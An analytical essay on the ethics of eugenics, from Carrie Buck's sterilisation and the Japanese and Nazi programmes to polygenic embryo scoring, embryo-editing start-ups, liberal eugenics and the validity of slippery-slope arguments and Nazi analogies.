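Galton was a conservative, but eugenics also appealed to the left. The American geneticist Hermann Muller, who admired the Bolshevik revolution, proposed in 1935 that women should volunteer to be inseminated with the sperm of unusually intelligent and cooperative men. Supporters also included feminist campaigners for birth control and socialist parties that wanted to limit who could have children as they reorganised the welfare state (Cavaliere, 2019, *The problem with reproductive freedom*). Japan's parliament passed its eugenics law unanimously. Opponents were also varied. Pope Pius XI condemned eugenic sterilisation in 1930, and the socialist biologist Alfred Russel Wallace called eugenics the meddling of a "scientific priestcraft". Labour members of parliament helped to defeat a British sterilisation bill in 1931.

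Many scientists and doctors endorsed the laws, and the operations were mostly legal. They continued after the war. Some American states sterilised more people in the 1950s and 1960s than before, and North Carolina's programme lasted until 1977. But eugenics societies did change their names, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and "eugenics" became an insult.

### Coercion

Philosophers have proposed several explanations of what made all this wrong, and Buchanan, Brock, Daniels and Wikler considered five in *From Chance to Choice*. One way to test an explanation is to look for a eugenic practice that lacked the supposed fault. If the practice was wrong anyway, the explanation is at best incomplete. If the practice seems harmless, the explanation gains support.

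The most popular answer is that eugenics was wrong because it was coercive. The philosopher Stephen Kershnar defends this view in a discussion on the University at Buffalo's *Institutions, Beliefs and Ethics* (2020), and accepts that it would allow governments to pay people to have children with higher IQs if the benefits exceeded the costs. Paul points out that critics of genetic engineering undermine their own case when they tell the history of eugenics as a story of state force, because hardly anyone expects the state to force parents to edit their children.

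Coercion explains most of the wrong in compulsory sterilisation, but American eugenicists also ran voluntary "fitter family" contests at agricultural fairs, where judges graded families much as they graded livestock. A travelling exhibit from the 1920s had a light that flashed every 15 seconds to show how often the public spent $100 on people with "bad heredity". This was much less serious than sterilising someone, but it still insulted disabled people and their families and helped build support for the sterilisation laws.

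The coercion account also gives little protection to people whom doctors judge unable to decide for themselves. In the same discussion, Kershnar defends sterilising people with severe cognitive disabilities, partly because they cannot validly consent to pregnancy. Virginia's officials likewise thought Carrie Buck was incompetent. Anyone who objects to sterilising a patient who really cannot consent needs a reason other than the lack of consent, such as what the operation does to her or what it implies about her worth.

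### Unequal respect

On another view, eugenics was wrong because it treated some people's lives as worth less than others'. *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction* lists this as one of two great evils of eugenics, alongside imposing eugenic policies on people who had not agreed to them. This view fits the language of Holmes and of the Japanese law, and it explains what was wrong with the fairs. Japan's Supreme Court used similar reasoning when it struck down the parts of the law that required consent as well as those that didn't, because they violated the rights to equality and to respect as an individual.

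In 1949 Muller warned that radiation and modern medicine were adding harmful mutations to the human gene pool, and hoped that those with the most mutations would choose not to have children. He singled out no race or class, and wrote that "we are all fellow mutants together". Most people will find this plan less offensive than the fairs, which supports the respect account. But a government that enforced it on everyone alike, without contempt for anyone, would still have done a grave wrong. Coercion and contempt are therefore separate wrongs, and the sterilisation laws involved both.

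### False science

Eugenicists made serious scientific mistakes. They treated poverty and petty crime as inherited traits and relied on crude diagnoses like "feeble-minded". Even when a condition was inherited, sterilisation often achieved little. Suppose a condition appears only in people with two copies of a gene variant, and affects 1 person in 10,000. If people choose partners at random, the variant makes up 1% of the copies of that gene, and healthy carriers have nearly all the copies of the variant. If no affected person has children, the variant's share falls from q to q/(1 + q) in one generation, here from 1% to 0.99%. Halving the number of affected people would take about 41 generations, or roughly a thousand years.

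The geneticist Reginald Punnett published a calculation of this kind in 1917, but most eugenicists who understood it carried on. For a condition that affected 1 person in 100, cases would fall by about 17% in the first generation, and they thought that was worthwhile.

The science behind eugenics was sometimes correct. The German law covered Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder that each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting. Doctors who sterilised these patients by force were right that the disease was hereditary, but they still wronged them. From 1952, Japan's law allowed boards to approve sterilisation for mental illness that was not hereditary, so no theory of heredity could justify those operations.

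Anyone who thinks false science was the only problem with eugenics has to accept forced sterilisation whenever the science is good. The philosopher Jonathan Anomaly comes close to this in *Defending eugenics* (2018). He calls the evidence in Buck's case flimsy but the case's moral principles defensible, as long as the state coerces only people who cannot make competent choices, the operation involves little pain or danger, and it either benefits the patient or prevents the birth of children who would probably do serious harm to others. His conditions are narrower than Virginia's, but Virginia's law also promised careful checks and a painless operation in the patient's interest, and the officials who wanted the operations ran the checks.

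### Who paid, and for whose benefit?

A related complaint is that eugenicists used people as a means to a better population. *Rare disease genomics and justice*, a 2026 workshop report, describes individuals and families subordinated to "the People or Progress". Holmes's comparison with soldiers is the clearest example. But Virginia's law required the superintendent to believe that the operation was best for the patient, and the order against Buck found that it would promote her welfare. Some doctors sincerely believed this, because a sterilised patient could leave the institution. The Colony did release Buck soon after the operation. Doctors there also sterilised her sister Doris but told her they were removing her appendix, and for decades she did not know why she couldn't have children. A doctor who thought he was doing Doris a favour was not using her for the good of the population, but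 he still wronged her.

Buchanan and his co-authors do not think a social goal is suspect in itself. Governments pursue public health for the whole population, and some early eugenicists supported free school meals and clinics for pregnant women. They think the main fault of eugenics was injustice, because poor, disabled and institutionalised people lost their chance to have children so that everyone else could have lower taxes and a supposedly fitter nation. Daniel Wikler reached a similar conclusion in a 1999 paper, after rejecting four other explanations.

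Unlike the other accounts, this one explains why it mattered that the law in Buck's case applied only to people in state institutions. Her lawyers objected to this limit, and Holmes dismissed their objection as the "usual last resort" of constitutional arguments. But the limit meant that a rich family could keep a disabled daughter at home, out of the law's reach.

Some eugenics placed no such burden on anyone. In California at the end of the 1970s, the millionaire Robert Graham founded the Repository for Germinal Choice, a sperm bank that was supposed to collect from Nobel laureates. Women used it voluntarily, and about 200 children were born. Many people found it distasteful because it ranked men by genetic worth, a complaint about respect that has little to do with unfair burdens. Unfairness also doesn't fully explain why forced sterilisation was wrong. If Virginia had chosen people to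 sterilise by lottery from every social class, the burden would have been fairly shared, but the operations would still have been wrong. A defender of the justice account can reply that no one should have to bear so heavy a burden for so small a gain. That seems right, but it is an objection to the size of the burden, not to how the state shared it out.

### Trusting the wrong experts

In *Institutions, beliefs and ethics* (2007), Allen Buchanan argued that many supporters of sterilisation held fairly ordinary moral views. They thought that people have rights but that the state may override them in an emergency, and experts told them there was one. He concluded that ethics should study how institutions lead people to form the factual beliefs they act on, a subject he calls social moral epistemology.

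This explains well how decent people came to support such laws, but it explains less well why the laws were wrong. Holmes's decision would have wronged Buck just as badly if he had reached it after years of careful research. The explanation also doesn't cover the worst crimes. The German government hid the killing of patients because it expected the public to object, so the killing did not depend on public trust in experts.

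Kershnar objects that Buchanan gives no argument that better institutions would have prevented the harm. The record is mixed. In 1936 a committee of the American Neurological Association reported that the evidence did not support compulsory sterilisation, but states went on sterilising people for decades. Legislators seem to have trusted the experts they already agreed with. But Buck's case would have looked very different to the Supreme Court if her lawyer had called an honest expert to examine her baby.

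In 1924 the philosopher Bertrand Russell called reducing "imbecility" "a most desirable object", but he predicted that governments would begin by sterilising imbeciles and then treat opposition to the state as proof of imbecility. Japan's ministry never went that far, but it did set targets. It complained to the prefectures in 1954 that they were performing far fewer operations than planned, and in 1957 that the number was below what it had budgeted for. Targets give a health department a reason to find more patients, whatever its doctors believe about heredity.

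## Is choosing or editing embryos a return to eugenics?

In the 1950s, Japan's health ministry set targets for improving heredity. No health ministry does so now. Couples choose among their own embryos and pay companies to help them. Defenders think leaving the choice to couples is the decisive difference from eugenics, while critics think some of the same wrongs can result from a market without any law. The strength of each argument depends partly on what the technology can do, which is now less than either the advertisements or the warnings suggest.

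### Embryo scores for sale

For several years, companies that advertised polygenic scores for embryos offered only disease risks. They refused to predict height or intelligence, although this would have been a trivial extension of their technology, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. Nucleus Genomics was the first to break publicly with this practice. In June 2025 it launched a $5,999 service that covered intelligence, baldness and left-handedness along with cancer and heart disease. In Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*, the bioethicists Arthur Caplan and James Tabery dismissed the service as marketing. Herasight now predicts height, body mass index, longevity and IQ, while Orchid sells only health predictions.

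Screening embryos can cost as much as $50,000 on top of IVF, according to NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026). The companies have scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, and dozens or possibly hundreds of children have been born from them. One customer, Christian Ward, has type 1 diabetes and wants to spare his child the constant worry about blood sugar. Another, Max Reilly, mainly wants his children to avoid Alzheimer's disease but would also like them to be as clever as possible. The main American bodies for medical genetics and fertility medicine say the scores are not yet reliable enough for this use.

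### How much can parents gain by choosing?

A couple that picks the highest-scoring of n embryos, instead of picking at random, can expect a gain of

gain = E(n) × √(r²/2) × σ.

Here σ is the trait's standard deviation, which is 15 points for IQ, and r² is the share of the variation between people that the score explains. E(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, or how many standard deviations the best of n embryos typically is above the average one. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. The formula halves r² because the embryos are siblings, and only about half of the variation in a score is within families.

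With five embryos and a score that explains 10% of the variation, the gain is 1.163 × √0.05 × 15, or about 3.9 IQ points.

| Embryos to choose from | Score explains 5% | Score explains 10% | Score explains 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 points | 1.9 points | 2.7 points |
| 5 | 2.8 points | 3.9 points | 5.5 points |
| 10 | 3.6 points | 5.2 points | 7.3 points |
| 20 | 4.4 points | 6.3 points | 8.9 points |

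Choosing among ten embryos instead of five raises the gain by only a third, and doubling the gain requires a polygenic score that explains four times as much of the variation in the trait.

The table's figures apply only if the embryo the couple picks becomes a child, but transfers often fail. If each transfer had a 50% chance of leading to a birth and the couple worked down the ranking, the expected gain from five embryos would fall from 3.9 points to 2.2. The outcome for any one family is also very uncertain, because the score misses many of the reasons siblings differ. If siblings' IQs correlate at 0.5, which is about typical, the top embryo of five has only a 63% chance of growing up to have a higher IQ than another of the five picked at random.

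Even 10% may be too high, because geneticists usually measure a score's accuracy by comparing unrelated people. Parents who carry variants linked to long schooling tend to have more money and more books, so their children do well partly because of the home. A variant may also be common in a region with good schools, or among families who marry people like themselves. Siblings share their home and their ancestry, so these differences don't help to tell one embryo from another. In 2022 Laurence Howe and colleagues compared siblings and found that the estimated genetic effects on schooling shrank by nearly half, and those on height by about a tenth. If a score's effect halves within families, the gain falls from 3.9 points to about two.

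Scores also work less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the people in the databases, who mostly have European ancestors. A score relies mostly on markers near the variants that matter, and a marker that accompanies such a variant in Europeans may not do so in Nigerians. How common the variants are also differs between populations, and living conditions may change their effects. Alicia Martin and colleagues estimated in 2019 that scores based on Europeans explained about 4.5 times less variation in people of African ancestry than in Europeans. The gain from choosing an embryo depends on the square root of the variation explained, so a Black couple would get roughly half the benefit for the same price.

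A large relative reduction in disease risk can be a small absolute one. If an illness affects 1 person in 100 and choosing the best embryo cuts the risk by 40%, 250 couples have to do this to prevent one case.

### What scientists can edit

Editing can in principle do more than selection, because it can give a child a variant that neither parent carries. *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Columbia University in which Dieter Egli's group edited PCSK9 and two blood genes. The group compared CRISPR, which cuts both strands of the DNA, with base editing, which nicks one strand and changes a single letter. CRISPR often broke chromosomes at the target, but in all 117 cells from base-edited embryos, the two chromosomes that carry the target genes were intact.

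The edits were less uniform. In one set of 77 cells from 13 embryos, 61% had the change in both copies of PCSK9, 23% had it in one copy and 16% had no change. Seven of the nine embryos the group examined cell by cell, at the four-cell stage or later, were mosaics, meaning their cells differed in their DNA. Clinics can safely remove only a few cells from an embryo for testing. If 16% of an embryo's cells lacked the edit and were scattered at random, a test of five cells would miss all of them 42% of the time. According to The New York Times, the Columbia group next plans to try editing embryos of about 100 cells, the stage at which clinics usually test them. If that worked, doctors could test first and edit only the embryos that needed it.

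Egli says in AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026) that he hopes to learn how to prevent abnormalities and make IVF safer and cheaper. The change his group made to PCSK9 copies the effect of natural variants that protect against heart disease, but geneticists don't know of anyone born with that exact change, so nobody could say from experience how such a child would fare.

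The only children known to have been edited as embryos are the three He Jiankui created. He recruited couples in which the father had HIV and used CRISPR to disable CCR5, a gene that HIV needs to enter cells. Washing the father's sperm already prevents infection at conception, so the edit was meant to protect the children later in life. The data he presented in November 2018 showed that he had not reproduced the natural variant that gives resistance, and one of the twin girls still had a working copy of the gene. In January 2026 he told The New York Times that all three children were healthy, but no independent doctor has confirmed this.

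### The companies that want edited babies

Three American start-ups were working towards embryo editing in 2025, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* reported that two of them, Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics, have since closed. Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, started another company, Origin Genomics, in March 2026. It says it will correct genes for severe inherited diseases, work only in the United States and submit to independent ethics review. In September it was still testing its technology in cells, according to Stein's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). The third start-up, Preventive, is still operating. Piquard's *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (2026) reports that its founder, Lucas Harrington, thinks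 editing could become "one of the most important health technologies of the century".

Very few couples need editing to avoid passing on a disease, because they can select an unaffected embryo unless every embryo will inherit the condition. Undark cites a 2019 estimate that, across 19 single-gene disorders, couples in this position account for fewer than a dozen American births a year. The numbers are higher elsewhere. Perhaps 200 couples in India are certain to pass on beta thalassaemia, and thousands in sub-Saharan Africa are certain to pass on sickle-cell disease, but most of these couples could not pay an American start-up.

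A company with a dozen possible customers a year has a strong reason to look for others. At a meeting in Berkeley in 2025, the biologist Max Berry, co-founder of the company Nucleostream, showed a slide that read "Germline Genetic Modification is Only for Enhancement". He said that nearly everyone in the room wanted smarter babies or something similar. Egli thinks it might be possible to combine three, four or perhaps five edits in one embryo. Hundreds or thousands of variants influence intelligence, each with a tiny effect, so five edits would change it very little. The first realistic targets for enhancement would be the few traits that depend heavily on single genes.

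### Bans and a proposed moratorium

A survey of 106 countries found that 96 had policies relevant to embryo editing, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *100+ countries have outlined legal restrictions on editing human embryos* (2021). Of these, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, a few of them with exceptions, and none explicitly allowed it. China made starting such a pregnancy a crime in 2021. South Africa's 2024 research guidelines set out conditions for heritable editing, although its health law appears to forbid it.

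The American ban is a condition that Congress has attached to the budget of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every year since 2015. Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Riders on the Storm Part 1* that the bill for 2027 bars the agency from spending money even to receive an application for such a trial. Congress has to renew the condition each year, so it could lapse without a proper debate. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, Tie has suggested state "Right to Try" laws as another way round the ban. Those laws typically let seriously ill patients take drugs that have passed an early safety trial, but no embryo edit has been through one.

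No American law restricts selecting embryos by polygenic score. The FDA does not check such tests before companies sell them, and in 2025 a federal court struck down the agency's attempt to regulate laboratory tests more closely. British clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions that the fertility regulator has approved, though some couples have obtained their embryos' raw genetic data and sent it to an American company for scoring.

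In May 2025 three organisations that represent developers of gene and cell therapies called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing. Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) lists the measures they want, including stronger legal prohibitions, no funding or academic rewards for unsanctioned work, and limits on access to equipment and materials. They repeated the call that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), after press reports about the start-ups. The reasons given in Smith and Hunt's *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (2026) are a lack of medical need, unproven safety, and unsettled questions of ethics and governance, including eugenics and inequality.

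These organisations have an interest because their members sell treatments to people who already have inherited diseases, and a scandal over edited babies could damage the whole field. But the mosaic embryos at Columbia support their worry about safety, and the estimate of a dozen births a year supports their view of medical need, at least in rich countries. If editing became safe within ten years, those two reasons would weaken, but the question about eugenics would remain.

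### Liberal eugenics

Nicholas Agar used the phrase "liberal eugenics" for a practice he thought morally different from the old eugenics. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, parents rather than the state would choose, following their own varied ideas of a good life, and the science would be sound. Agar compares genes with upbringing. Parents may send a child to music lessons, so he sees no reason to forbid a genetic change with a similar effect merely because it is genetic. But he would forbid choices that leave a child with fewer ways to live. In 1974, Robert Nozick had imagined a similar "genetic supermarket" in which no central authority decides what future people should be like.

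Julian Savulescu and John Harris go further, arguing that parents have a moral duty to select or enhance their children. Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence (2001) holds that parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one expected to have the best life. Harris argues that the duty to enhance children has the same source as the duty to cure them. Both think the law should not enforce these duties, because parents' freedom to decide also matters.

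The principle is hard to reconcile with pluralism. If one child can be expected to have the best life, couples who choose differently are making a mistake. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *A Not-So-New Eugenics* (2011) that the views of Harris and Savulescu are closer to the old eugenics than they admit. Someone who cares mainly about consequences needs a further reason not to let the state push parents towards the right choice. Which life goes best also depends on how other people behave. In a racist society a lighter-skinned child may expect an easier life, so the principle seems to imply that parents should go along with the prejudice. Savulescu can answer that parents should fight racism instead, and that choosing a lighter-skinned child would make prejudice worse for others. This is a good reply, but it means that parents must consider more than which child would have the best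 life. Agar's version avoids the problem because it only permits parents to choose.

### Is the dispute about a word?

Some philosophers accept the label. Veit, Anomaly and colleagues (*Can ‘eugenics’ be defended?*, 2021) note that one published definition of eugenics covers any decision meant to improve the genetic heritage of a child, a community or humanity. By that definition, everyone who accepts prenatal testing would be a eugenicist, as would people who support genetic counselling for groups at risk of Tay-Sachs disease. The philosopher Philip Kitcher and the historian Daniel Kevles use the word even more broadly, for policies that predictably change who is born even if nobody intends it, which would include subsidies for contraception.

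Veit and colleagues, who include Agar and Peter Singer, conclude that the argument should be about particular practices, not about what to call them. They use Agar's distinction between practices that are morally wrong in every instance, such as slavery, and practices that are morally problematic because they have good and bad instances. They put eugenics in the second group. They see some use in keeping the word because it makes people careful, while a phrase like "genetic enhancement" hides the history.

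They are right that the label proves nothing. If a definition of eugenics covers both Carrie Buck's sterilisation and a couple's test for Tay-Sachs, meeting it is no reason to condemn the test or to be reassured about it. A critic who calls embryo scoring eugenics usually means that it shares something bad with the old programmes. Whether it does is a question of fact and morality that agreeing on a definition doesn't settle.

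### Pressure without a law

Nobody forces couples to score their embryos, so the most obvious wrong of the old eugenics programmes is missing. But the sociologist Troy Duster argued in *Backdoor to Eugenics* (1990) that eugenics would return without any government announcing it, through screening and treatment programmes that each look reasonable.

Sex selection is the best evidence that private choices can do the harm Duster feared. After ultrasound scans became cheap, parents in India and China aborted many millions of female fetuses. The United Nations Population Fund estimated in 2020 that sex selection still prevents more than a million girls from being born each year, although India banned the practice in 1994. Families wanted to avoid dowry costs and needed a son to support them in old age, and in China the state also limited births. The harm can be undone. South Korea had about 116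 newborn boys for every 100 girls in 1990, but the ratio was nearly normal by 2007, as daughters' prospects and parents' attitudes changed.

Polygenic scoring is a much weaker tool than ultrasound, which is cheap and usually right about sex. A polygenic score predicts little, and IVF accounts for only 2.6% of American births. If every American couple using IVF picked the best of five embryos for IQ and gained 3.9 points, the average of all newborns would rise by a tenth of a point. Prenatal testing for single conditions is more powerful, since 80 to 90% of parents end the pregnancy after certain diagnoses. Genetic counsellors try not to steer their clients, though some scholars doubt that this is possible. Marteau and Drake's study of blame suggests how disapproval could steer parents even if counsellors don't.

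Institutions can also put pressure on people without forcing them. From the 1980s the Church of Cyprus required couples to show that they had been tested for thalassaemia before it would marry them, but it married them whatever the result. This was far less coercive than Virginia's sterilisation law, but the couples' choice was still not quite free. An insurer that charged more for children whose parents had refused screening would be more coercive than the Church, and legislators can forbid this before any insurer tries it.

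Governments that use force over embryos today mostly do so to prevent selection or editing. A defender of liberal eugenics could fairly say that a ban also lets the state decide who may be born.

### Which lives count as better?

Disability scholars have argued since the 1980s that selecting against a condition insults the people who have it. Adrienne Asch, a blind bioethicist, thought that prenatal testing lets one trait stand for the whole child, so that parents who wanted a baby reject this one because of a single fact. She supported the right to abortion and did not want to ban testing, but she believed parents usually decide with a mistaken picture of disabled lives. Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger found in 1999 that 54% of people with serious disabilities rated their quality of life as excellent or good. In a 2011 survey by Brian Skotko and colleagues, nearly 99% of respondents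 with Down syndrome said they were happy with their lives, though the respondents were probably better off than average.

The usual reply is that a parent can want to avoid a condition without thinking less of people who have it. Christian Ward is choosing against his own disease, type 1 diabetes, and it would be odd to say that he holds diabetics in contempt. But *Can 'eugenics' be defended?* reports that one of its co-authors, who also has type 1 diabetes, is uneasy about campaigns to eradicate it because he might lose the fellowship of others who share his condition, though he supports efforts to prevent it. Singer makes a similar point about cochlear implants. Some critics call it genocide if implants mean that fewer people are deaf, but he argues that this would be a genocide with no victims.

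This reply only partly answers Asch's objection, because an implant helps a child who already exists, while selection replaces one possible child with another. The objection shows that parents need better information, ideally from disabled people and their families, but not that choosing is wrong.

Embryo selection is more like the old eugenics when the law ranks embryos. In 2002 the American couple Sharon Duchesneau and Candy McCullough, who are both deaf, drew criticism for choosing a deaf sperm donor in the hope of having a deaf child. In 2008 Parliament forbade British clinics to prefer an embryo with a serious abnormality over one without it. Supporters wanted to protect children, and most liberal eugenicists accept that limit on parents' choices. Many deaf people took the law as an official statement that they should not have been born. Leaving such rare choices to the couple and the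 clinic would avoid that message and affect very few children.

Advertising also ranks people, though without the force of law. Nucleus advertised on New York's subway with the slogan "have your best baby", and its founder, Kian Sadeghi, says that parents just want a child who is a better version of themselves. Unlike the fitter family contests of the 1920s, the ads don't call anyone a burden on the taxpayer. They flatter the customer, but a passenger with a disability may still notice that people with disabilities are left out. Fabo (2026), in *Reproductive Tech That Promises Smart Babies Is Peddling Soft Eugenics*, makes this kind of charge from the left. From the right, the Heritage Foundation's *The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening* objects that screening selects which children are "allowed to be born".

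### Parents' power over the child

Some critics object to one person designing another's genes, which hardly figured in the old eugenics. Jürgen Habermas argued in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001) that a person whose genes someone else designed cannot regard herself as the author of her own life on equal terms with others. She can argue with her parents about how they raised her but cannot undo their edit. He would accept only changes that the future person would surely agree to, such as preventing a terrible disease.

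Nobody chooses her own genes, whether she was conceived by chance or edited as an embryo. Habermas would answer that nobody planned the genes of a child conceived by chance, and that knowing your parents edited you to be a violinist feels different from happening to have a good ear. That seems right for some people, but a demanding upbringing can have the same effect, and nobody proposes to ban that. His argument also fits editing much better than selection. Parents who choose an embryo for its genetic score change nothing in the child, who would not have existed if they had chosen differently.

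Michael Sandel objects to the parents' attitude. He thinks that love includes accepting a child as given, and that the urge to control who the child will be damages that acceptance even if the attempt succeeds and nobody is coerced. Tabery worries about what happens when the attempt fails. He imagines parents saying "We paid for you to be smart" to a child who does badly at school. At present such disappointment is the more realistic danger, since the scores give parents very little control and paying for them encourages parents to think they have more. It is hard to know yet whether parents treat children chosen this way differently, because the oldest are only about six.

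### Better science, sold by the people who profit

The defenders' claim about science is partly true. Tests for single-gene disorders are reliable, and polygenic scores are based on DNA from hundreds of thousands of people, whereas Virginia's doctors relied on labels like "feeble-minded". Many scientists endorsed sterilisation in the 1920s, but professional societies now warn against embryo scoring and call for a halt to heritable editing.

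One old problem does recur, because the people who make the predictions also profit from them. In 2024 The Guardian reported that Heliospect Genomics was promising clients gains of more than six IQ points from testing 100 embryos. By the formula above, a score that explains only about 5% of the variation would be enough for this, so the arithmetic is plausible. But a typical IVF cycle yields 10 to 20 eggs and only a few embryos fit to transfer, so getting 100 embryos would take many cycles, each with hormone injections and surgery for the woman. Susan Klugman, a former president of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, says that parents who select for one trait may unknowingly select for a disease. Some variants linked to longer schooling, for example, are also linked to bipolar disorder.

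The companies reply that they have validated their scores carefully. Regulators could settle this by requiring them, before they sell a score, to publish how well it distinguishes siblings and how well it works in each ancestry group, so bad science is the easiest of the old eugenics' wrongs to prevent.

### Who gains, and who bears the risk?

The old eugenics programmes put burdens on poor and institutionalised people for the supposed benefit of everyone else. Couples who score embryos mostly bear the burdens themselves, but with editing, the child bears the risk. He Jiankui's experiment resembles the old abuses most in this respect. The parents agreed to it, but he still exposed healthy embryos to a new and dangerous procedure for little medical benefit, largely to be the first to do it.

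Few customers want to improve the population, but some of the technology's promoters do. The physicist Stephen Hsu, who co-founded an embryo-testing company, told the Berkeley meeting that historians would remember it as the time when "humans seized control of their own evolution". Several participants told Undark that a blogger known for writing about race and intelligence attended. Katie Hasson, who directs the Center for Genetics and Society (2026), an advocacy group in California, thinks such talk reveals a plan to mass-produce a superior form of humanity. Her group warns that efforts to make heritable editing seem normal are especially dangerous while billionaires are investing in it. She describes the ambition of some founders accurately, but they cannot achieve it in the near future.

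Inequality is a more likely result. Suppose a rich family picks the best of five embryos in every generation and gains 3.9 IQ points each time. If the children always marry people from outside such families, each marriage halves the inherited advantage, so the total never exceeds 7.8 points. If they marry only within such families, the advantage grows by 3.9 points a generation and reaches about 16 points after four generations, slightly more than one standard deviation. Both figures halve if the score works only half as well within families. Creating a hereditary upper class this way would take a century of IVF and strict intermarriage, and by then the price would probably have fallen.

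A government could close the gap sooner by paying for embryo scoring, as Israel already pays for most IVF. But officials would then have to decide which traits were worth public money. If they funded scoring only to prevent serious diseases, they could avoid judging the value of intelligence or height, but only parents who could pay for it themselves would be able to select for those traits.

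## When is a comparison with Nazi medicine or other abuses of science apt?

People also cite abuses other than eugenics in arguments about new technologies. Opponents of assisted dying point to the murder of German psychiatric patients, and people who distrust medical research point to the Tuskegee syphilis study. Some of these comparisons are good arguments, but others are little more than insults.

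### What an analogy has to show

Someone who argues from a past abuse has to show that the past and present cases share a feature, that this feature made the past case wrong or disastrous, and that no difference between the cases cancels its effect. Nazi Germany campaigned against smoking, and German scientists were among the first to link it to lung cancer. A modern anti-smoking campaign has this in common with Nazi policy, but discouraging smoking was not one of the Nazis' wrongs. First Things' *That Nazi Thing* makes the general point that a policy is not evil merely because the Nazis adopted it.

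Most serious disputes over these comparisons concern how the two cases differ. Suppose a researcher gives a new drug to people with dementia who cannot consent. The concentration camp experiments were wrong in large part because the subjects did not consent, so the comparison has some force. It loses most of that force if the drug may help the patient, his daughter has agreed to his taking part, and she can withdraw him at any time. It regains that force if the researcher chose patients who had no relatives to object.

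A historical case can also refute a principle, and this takes much less. If someone says that doctors should always obey the law, the German law that required them to report patients for sterilisation is a sufficient counterexample. *The Irresistible 'Nazi' Taboo*, in the Los Angeles Times, defends this use of Nazi examples because they test a rule without likening anyone to Hitler.

### The arithmetic of a slippery slope

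A slippery-slope argument predicts that a first step, even if harmless in itself, will lead to something terrible. *Trust increases euthanasia acceptance* notes that the connection between the steps can be logical or practical. It is logical if the reason for the first step is equally a reason for the next. For example, if a law allows assisted death because suffering is unbearable, it is hard to refuse someone whose unbearable suffering will last another 30 years. The connection is practical if people get used to each change and then accept a further one.

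If a disaster such as mass murder is four steps away, and each step has a 70% chance of happening once the previous one has happened, the chance of reaching the disaster is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. A listener who finds every step likely may wrongly conclude that the disaster is likely too. But a 24% chance of mass murder would still be an excellent reason not to take the first step.

These figures can rise if a court rules that the law cannot give one group a right and refuse it to another, if companies that profit from the first step lobby for the second, or if officials who would have objected resign. If each step became 90% likely, the chance of reaching the end would be 66%. Elections, a free press, compulsory reporting and a doctor's right to refuse lower the figures. Even one strong barrier can make reaching the end very unlikely. If the first three steps stay at 70% but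 the last has only a 5% chance, the chance of reaching the end falls below 2%.

The estimate for each step should also take the earlier steps into account. Suppose half of all countries are permissive, with a 95% chance of taking each step, and half are cautious, with a 45% chance. Someone who doesn't know which kind of country they live in should give the first step a 70% chance. The chance of taking all four steps is 43%, whereas treating the steps as independent would give 24%. A country that has already taken two steps is probably permissive, so the third step should be given a higher chance than the first.

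Finally, the critic has to subtract the chance that the disaster would happen anyway. For example, banning assisted dying would not save patients from a dictatorship that would murder them whatever the earlier law said.

### Did Nazi medical crimes start small?

The best-known slippery-slope argument in medicine comes from Leo Alexander, an American psychiatrist who advised the prosecution when the United States tried German doctors at Nuremberg. In *Medical Science Under Dictatorship*, Alexander (1949) argued that the crimes "had started from small beginnings". Doctors first accepted that some lives were not worth living, but applied this only to the severely and chronically ill. The category then grew to include the socially unproductive, political opponents, people of unwanted races and finally all non-Germans.

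Alexander's example of successful resistance was the Netherlands. In December 1941 the German governor there ordered doctors to help maintain their patients' health and physical efficiency, and called this a public task. The order sounded harmless, but the doctors thought it would require them to serve the labour supply and give up medical secrecy. They gave up their licences and saw patients in secret. The Germans sent 100 of them to concentration camps, but the rest still refused to comply. According to Alexander, no Dutch doctor took part in euthanasia or in sterilisation for non-medical reasons.

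Historians have found several problems with his account. In *Not a Slippery Slope or Sudden Subversion*, Hanauske-Abel (1996) uses German medical journals from 1933 to argue that the image of a slope makes deliberate choices by the profession's leaders look like an accident. In November 1932, before Hitler took office, the two largest doctors' associations asked the government for a law on eugenic sterilisation. The following March their elected president offered Hitler their services and gave up his post to a Nazi colleague, with unanimous approval. The new government had to restrain doctors who were too eager to sterilise people.

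He is right about responsibility, but this does not refute the forecast, since people can choose each step freely and still be more likely to take it because they took the last one. The order of events is a bigger problem for Alexander. The government began persecuting Jews in 1933, six years before doctors began killing patients, so hatred of Jews did not grow out of contempt for the sick. The Dutch case also weakens Alexander's argument, because the doctors there refused the first step and the Germans still murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews.

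Other countries took some of the early steps and went no further. *Psychiatry during the Nazi era* describes a 1942 debate in the American Journal of Psychiatry in which Foster Kennedy, a professor of neurology at Cornell, argued for killing some children with severe intellectual disabilities. American states were sterilising thousands of people at the time, but no state adopted his proposal. *Human dignity in the Nazi era* argues that Germany was unique because a totalitarian regime imposed such beliefs. Dictatorship and war probably raised the chances of the later steps much more than the doctors' attitudes did.

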